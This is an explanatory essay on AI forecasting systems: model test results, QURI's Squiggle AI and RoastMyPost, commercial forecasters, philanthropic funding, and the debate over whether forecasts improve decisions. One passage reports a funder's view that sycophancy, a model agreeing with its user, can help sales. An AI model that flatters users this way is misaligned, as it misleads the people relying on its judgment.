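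For causal questions, the November paper used a disease simulator instead. The models received a report on an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people and forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. Without any vaccine, however, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the report. Gooen's design would have the system run such equations itself, and these results favour that approach over relying on a model's judgment.

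The tests put the models at a disadvantage in two ways. The researchers requested the lowest available reasoning settings, and the models received only a summary of each world, while the replays started from its full state. The vaccine test was easy in one respect, because the prompt stated the intervention and the models did not have to identify a hidden confounder, as the council would have to.

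Lee and colleagues found two other errors that could matter more to a council than the trouble with conditionals. In a simulated city, every model overestimated rare events, with average forecasts between 5% and 30% for events whose true chance averaged 1.5%. If a system made the same kind of error about the river and put the yearly chance of a flood at 5% instead of 2%, a barrier that removed three-quarters of the risk would appear to have a benefit of about £294 million instead of £118 million. A barrier costing £150 million would then wrongly appear worth building.

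The models also underestimated how high values could go. Outcomes should exceed a good 75th-percentile forecast no more than a quarter of the time. They exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts 56% of the time in Freeciv, 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in historical American measles data, 20 weeks ahead. A hospital that stocked only enough supplies for that measles forecast would usually have run short.

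### Why good human forecasts went unused

People knew how to make accurate forecasts long before language models could, but few governments or companies adopted the practice. Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it. Some of the reasons are about power, since a public track record exposes senior people's errors. Also, a minister with one large decision to make may not care that a forecaster did well on average across 200 unrelated questions.

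Forecasters are often asked the wrong questions for the decision at hand. The financial columnist Matt Levine cites the bidding war for Warner. Traders on prediction markets could bet on who would buy the company, but a shareholder such as BlackRock wanted to know how each result would affect its investment. Wei Li, BlackRock's chief investment strategist, has called point forecasting for strategic horizons "basically pointless" and prefers scenarios. Michael Story, who spent time in Downing Street, recalls Dominic Cummings saying that some of the most useful material he circulated in the pandemic explained how the situation worked and contained no forecasts.

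The funding example shows that a question is worth asking only if its answer could change the decision. Suppose the foundation puts a programme's chance of success at 40%, so that funding it is worth 0.4 on average. The answer to a question, perhaps about a pilot study, would move that estimate to either 60% or 20%, with equal probability. The foundation would fund the programme at 60%, expecting 3.6, and decline at 20%, getting nothing. The average is 1.8, so the answer is worth the difference, 1.4. If another question could only move the estimate to 42% or 38%, its answer would be worth nothing, however accurate, because the foundation would fund the programme either way.

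Between 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find better forecasting questions by interviewing experts about which events would most change their view of a topic, a method it calls conditional trees. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would tell them about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The average question from the interviews was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The exact ratio is unreliable with only eight people, but a difference this large suggests that the platforms' questions were poorly suited to this purpose. The study measured how far an answer would move a forecaster's estimate, so it doesn't show whether anyone's decision would change.

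Specialists in foresight, an older discipline that works mostly with scenarios, explain the lack of uptake differently. They find that people act on a model of a problem when they have helped to build it. The economics writer Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a scenario exercise gets experts and decision-makers to think through a problem together, and that they lose this if they ask a machine for the answer, much as a student who has AI write an essay misses the work of drafting it. Harford cites Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A system that does nearly all the work, as Gooen envisaged, would give up this benefit unless its designers left some of the thinking to people.

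### Could cheap AI forecasts succeed where people's did not?

Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so clients could commission few questions. An AI system can answer a councillor's own question about a particular barrier the same afternoon, along with forty more about different heights. This addresses much of the complaint that somebody else chooses the questions. It helps less when the councillor doesn't know what to ask, although a system can also suggest questions. Tools such as Metaculus's Radiant also let users link forecasts into a map of a problem.

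AI forecasters could also explain their forecasts better than human competitors. A person trying to win a tournament has no reason to spend hours writing a clear account of the evidence, and may have a reason to hide it, but an AI system will write one when instructed. It could cite a source for each claim, record searches that found nothing, and save its conclusions for later forecasts. If the results are public, chatbots can pass them on to people who would never visit a forecasting site. Publication might also force leaders to confront evidence against a strategy they are attached to, which they can easily avoid if they only ask questions in private.

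The Forecasting Research Institute has built a public example, a dashboard introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). It shows the median of four leading models' estimates of the chance of various disasters. According to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models forecast weekly, and each does its own research and gives a short rationale with its main sources. In September the models estimated a 0.47% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by 2050. Human experts had estimated 2% by 2050 on a similar question.

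This difference is hard to act on. The models' estimate may be too high, since models overestimated rare events in the simulated city, but the experts' may be too low, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The dashboard also reports that when each model was told to assume AI progress over the next six months at its own 75th-percentile forecast, its estimate of the risk by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. An official should not use that result to estimate the effect of a policy to slow AI down, since whatever speeds up progress might also change the risk in other ways.

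AI does fairly well at making forecasts cheaper, more relevant and better explained, but it does much less about people's motives for ignoring them. An official can ignore an AI forecast that threatens a favourite project, just as they could ignore a human one.

### What experiments can measure

*AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the 991-person experiment in which AI assistants made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Participants answered six forecasting questions and could consult an assistant throughout. One group's assistant was designed to advise like a superforecaster, and another's was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often such events usually happen). The control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

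Both assistants produced gains in that range over the control group. Answers to one question included extreme outliers, and without that question the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the deliberately bad one by 29%. The experiment doesn't show why the bad assistant helped. People may have discounted its overconfidence and used the rest of what it told them, or they may have benefited simply from having a number to start from, which the control group lacked. The researchers also found no consistent evidence that the assistants helped weaker forecasters more than stronger ones, or harmed the group's combined forecast by making answers too similar.

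Schoenegger and colleagues measured forecasts rather than decisions, which are much harder to measure. If forecasts reverse one decision in ten in the funding example, and each reversal improves the result by 1.2 on average, the average gain is 0.12 per decision, while individual results vary between −6 and +10. A trial that gave forecasts to a random half of funders would need roughly 60,000 decisions in each half for an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level. A survey of whether the funders liked the forecasts would need far fewer people, but funders could like the forecasts even if they never improved a decision.

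In a more efficient trial, funders would write down their choice before seeing the forecast. If they wanted to fund a programme but the forecast was unfavourable, they would fund it anyway and record the result. About 290 such programmes would be enough, and finding them would take about 2,900 decisions. A large insurer could run an equivalent trial on its claims, but a city council deciding on flood barriers could not, because it might make only one such decision in a generation.

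## Who built and funded such systems, and what came of it?

Gooen thought projects in this field were most likely to fail by having no impact, and in *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting* he gave two reasons this might happen to nonprofits. If language models improved much faster than the software around them, the large AI companies might do all the useful work. Firms would also sell any tool with an obvious market, so nonprofits might struggle to find a role. He also expected people to settle on one or two complex systems and ignore smaller rivals, even those with a few unusually good features.

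### QURI's tools

QURI wrote Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates. Users enter ranges instead of single numbers, such as 1 to 4 hours saved per month, and the program carries the uncertainty through to the answer. QURI found that even highly skilled experts struggled with the programming and often made errors. In January 2025 it released Squiggle AI, which writes the program for users. Gooen described how it works in *Introducing Squiggle AI*.

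A user types a question, such as whether a ten-person nonprofit should pay for the office chat service Slack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic language model, receives a long set of notes on Squiggle and drafts a program. The software runs the program, and if it fails, Claude repairs the code until it works. Claude can then revise its estimates and write documentation, as many times as the user asks. A finished Squiggle model usually has 100 to 200 lines, takes 20 seconds to three minutes to produce, and costs 10 to 35 cents. The Slack model assumed that a searchable chat history would save each user 1 to 4 hours a month, and it estimated a return of about ten times the cost.

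A commenter raised a harder example, the European Union's rule that caps must stay attached to plastic bottles. Gooen ran the question several times. With researched data added, the models estimated the cost at about €5.1 billion and the benefit at 30 to 3,000 years of healthy life. At €150,000 a year, the top of the models' range, 3,000 years are worth €450 million, so the benefit would have to be about eleven times larger to cover the cost. That result depends on the benefit range, which Gooen noticed the models had guessed directly instead of building up from parts. He thought the range wildly overconfident if it was meant to include sea life, which the rule exists partly to protect.

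QURI had no quantitative measure of Squiggle AI's quality, partly because nobody knows the right answer to most cost-effectiveness questions. Gooen reported that each model took him 10 to 30 minutes, down from two or three hours. Thirty people outside the team had run the tool 168 times in the months before the announcement. One commenter who tried it got the charts he wanted faster by asking Claude directly, and expected Claude to improve within months. Improvements to Claude also helped Squiggle AI, which ran on it. Gooen agreed that Claude and ChatGPT were hard to beat at many things, and suggested that Claude might one day call Squiggle AI when it needed a model.

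Gooen introduced QURI's next tool, RoastMyPost, in *Announcing RoastMyPost* (December 2025). It separately checks the facts, spelling, reasoning, arithmetic, links and forecasts in a blog post or research document. Gooen warned of a significant rate of false alarms and therefore recommended using the tool to flag passages for human review, not to issue public verdicts. It helped one user find two real problems in a post, but its fallacy check kept objecting that the introduction made unjustified leaps. The justifications were in the second half, and presumably the software had split the post into chunks, so the checker never saw them. If so, the scaffolding was at fault, and a model given the whole post might not have raised these objections.

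Gooen's proposal for "opinion fuzzing", on QURI's blog, addresses how a model's judgment changes with the wording of the question. A funder who wants an opinion on a grant application, for example, could ask four models, in five wordings each, to answer from three simulated points of view, which gives 60 answers. Their spread shows how much a single answer depends on those choices. Averaging them also removes some of the error, though less than the number of answers suggests. If single answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 60 has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points when their errors are independent, but about 14 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the models were trained on similar text. Gooen thought the idea simple but said it needed careful tooling to be practical.

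By then QURI was mainly Gooen himself. In June 2026, after about seven years, he announced that QURI would stop developing new software and doing new research. Squiggle Hub, RoastMyPost and Guesstimate, an older estimation tool, would stay online, with enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance. Gooen felt constrained by how much computing QURI could afford and had become more worried that powerful AI would arrive soon. Google DeepMind had offered him a job in AI safety, and he judged that taking it had a higher expected value than continuing.

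The shortage of computing fits his 2024 warning, since a large lab has far more computing than a charity, but the job fits it less well because Google DeepMind hired him for safety work rather than to build forecasting tools. When a reader asked why Squiggle and Guesstimate had not become businesses, Gooen said the market was small and a company would probably have had to change the product to grow. He also doubted that Squiggle offered large companies enough, especially as language models became more powerful, and he was more motivated to help altruistic researchers than to sell to corporations.

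### Forecasts for sale

FutureSearch sought paying users. It let Alexander try its forecaster, and he described the result in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in July 2026. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked how likely it was that the American rate of these infections would fall by half by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources.

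Its explanation listed several obstacles. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine research had failed. The project's own plan left little time for trials and approval before 2040, and people might not bother with a regular nasal spray for a mild illness. If four obstacles each had an even chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all of them would be about 6%, so a low forecast is reasonable even if no single obstacle is decisive. But the system also counted the lack of national data on colds, which would make a fall hard to prove. A donor would want a forecast that left this problem out, because a donor cares whether people catch fewer colds.

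Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. Their agreement suggests that the machine gave about the same forecast a skilled person would have, for much less money. It is weaker evidence that 7% is right, because all three could have relied on the same public information and made the same mistake.

Anyone could sign up for FutureSearch, but Alexander named no customers and described no decision that a customer had changed. He reported that a founder said the company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one built to gain or lose independently of the overall market. The founder also claimed similar margins on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Alexander believed him but published no trading record. If the 25% figure covers one year and such a portfolio's returns have a standard deviation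 of 15 percentage points, a manager with no skill would do this well about one year in twenty. Managers with good results are also the most likely to mention them at a conference.

Preseen's founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat this, because the system had taken most of the easy money and others with similar systems were competing for the rest. If these accounts are accurate, companies found the obvious market quickly, as Gooen expected. Alexander thought the large AI companies would copy the forecasting start-ups, since little stops them from adding the same feature to ChatGPT or Claude.

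### What the funders tried to buy

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for AI that would improve forecasting and reasoning. Its *Request for Proposals* offered about $8–10 million in total, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. The writers consulted Gooen, among others.

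The programme's answer to his warning was to fund work that AI companies might not do by default. Coefficient Giving expected companies to reduce obvious errors, such as invented court cases, because customers would complain about them. It expected less progress on subtler faults that do not hurt sales. Sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, can even help sales because people like it. The funder also wanted tools that trace a claim to its original source, and tools that read an argument between two people and suggest a bet to settle it. Applicants could strengthen their case with evidence that decision-makers wanted the product, but the funder did not require it.

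Applications to the programme closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the programme's parent, the Forecasting Fund, and expected to support fewer projects than planned. Gooen later told a reader that the fund had "closed fairly quickly". Coefficient Giving confirms that the fund has been inactive since 30 March, although key forecasting grants continue through other funds, including one for AI. Benjamin Tereick had led the fund since 2023, so it lasted roughly three years. Coefficient Giving gave no reason in its notices, so the closure is weak evidence that it judged forecasting a failure. The fund's closure made fundraising harder for small groups. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported QURI, is also closing, according to *Closing the LTFF*.

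Other funders committed smaller sums. The Cosmos Institute and FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, set up a pool of $1 million in cash and computing credits for AI that helps people seek the truth. According to Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants*, a typical award is $1,000 to $10,000, and the builder has 90 days to produce a working prototype. One past grantee built Priori, which identifies choices hidden in an AI's answer, such as its tone and emphasis, and lets the user change them. Another turned text into diagrams and then founded a start-up, and two had papers accepted at major conferences. These are good results for grants of this size, but they are outcomes for the builders, and none of the highlighted projects is a forecasting system. The Future of Life Foundation also ran a fellowship in 2025 for people building AI tools for reasoning. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*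 asked for automated forecasting systems and open-source research assistants. In 2026 Foresight Institute funded Gooen's work on using language models to evaluate documents about long-term strategy and priorities. His main project at the time was LongtermWiki, a knowledge base on AI safety.

### The argument over charity money

In 2026 a former top-ranked trader on Manifold argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and achieved little. He compared forecasting to cryptocurrency, as a tool whose fans go looking for problems to solve. Supporters of other causes could point to about 200,000 lives saved by one malaria charity, or hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, but he knew of no comparable case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. He added that if forecasts were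 so useful, funders would mostly pay for forecasts on important questions, but they had mostly paid for platforms and tools. He thought the funding continued because forecasting was fun and had become part of the community's culture.

His total is rough. The Swift Centre, a forecasting group he had listed as receiving millions, replied that it had not, and that most of its income came from organisations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions. At the time, it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. Paying clients are better evidence of demand than grants, although clients sometimes ignore the advice they pay for. The Swift Centre agreed that funders had put too much into platforms and research. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* makes the same complaint, and adds that even effective altruist organisations struggle to use forecasts in their decisions.

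Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, defended forecasting in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated*. He said the Institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and had advised senior American national security officials, but that he couldn't publish most of the details. He also argued that AI would soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. Critics replied that informing a policy doesn't necessarily improve it. One thought the companies would have behaved the same way without the Institute, and another wanted evidence that its influence had been good. Rosenberg answered that the Institute shows its confidential case studies to its funders and lets them judge. That may be unavoidable, but outsiders can check little besides citations, which measure attention to the work rather than its effect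 on decisions.

A superforecaster at Founders Pledge took a position between the two. He doubted that further gains in precision were worth funding, because he knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one. But when he investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, almost everyone he interviewed valued the process more than the numbers, because it made people ask useful questions and state their disagreements. This evidence supports human forecasting more than automated systems.

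A commenter reported that Coefficient Giving's fund granted $15.9 million in 2025. Forecasts would cover that amount if they made $1.59 billion of other spending 1% more effective. Rosenberg noted that governments and philanthropists spend many billions on AI policy, so the target is within reach, but nobody in the dispute had measured whether forecasts produce a 1% improvement. The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for social science forecasts, said she was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. Until someone reports the results of such a trial, the critic is right that evidence is missing, but its absence isn't enough to support his conclusion that funding should stop.

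### Has any institution changed a decision?

The best public example of an institutional decision with a traceable link to forecasts involved human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in which participants predicted that AI systems would soon score near the maximum on most existing benchmarks. They also found that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. Rosenberg says the results partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and that its public explanation cites the tournament. However, Coefficient Giving had also commissioned research from the Institute, so it was unusually receptive, and nobody knows whether it would have launched the programme anyway.

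No project built on language models has an equally good public example. Rosenberg says senior national security officials were interested in the Institute's finding that AI could soon match top forecasters, but their interest doesn't show that the finding influenced a decision. In February 2026, Metaculus announced Radiant, a forecast-mapping tool for strategic decision-makers that included AI help with writing the questions. Months later it was still a prototype, and users could not add their own plan to see how it would fare.

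Alexander, an enthusiast for these systems, set their forecasts aside the first time they seriously conflicted with his views. He asked both commercial systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement was putting money and effort into. FutureSearch gave the treaty a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He was troubled but did not give up on it, reasoning that such an unusual event was probably outside what the systems were good at. He may well be right, and a 1% chance can be worth pursuing if the stakes are high enough.

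Gooen's warning has been most accurate about markets. Companies moved into trading and paid forecasts, while QURI's tools found few users and its funding was hard to replace. The large labs have not yet taken over the specialised work, since Cassi AI had the top system on ForecastBench in July, but general models are only months behind. Nonprofits have been most useful in a role the warning did not mention, testing everyone else's forecasters in public, because companies that sell forecasts have little reason to pay for a fair comparison with their rivals.
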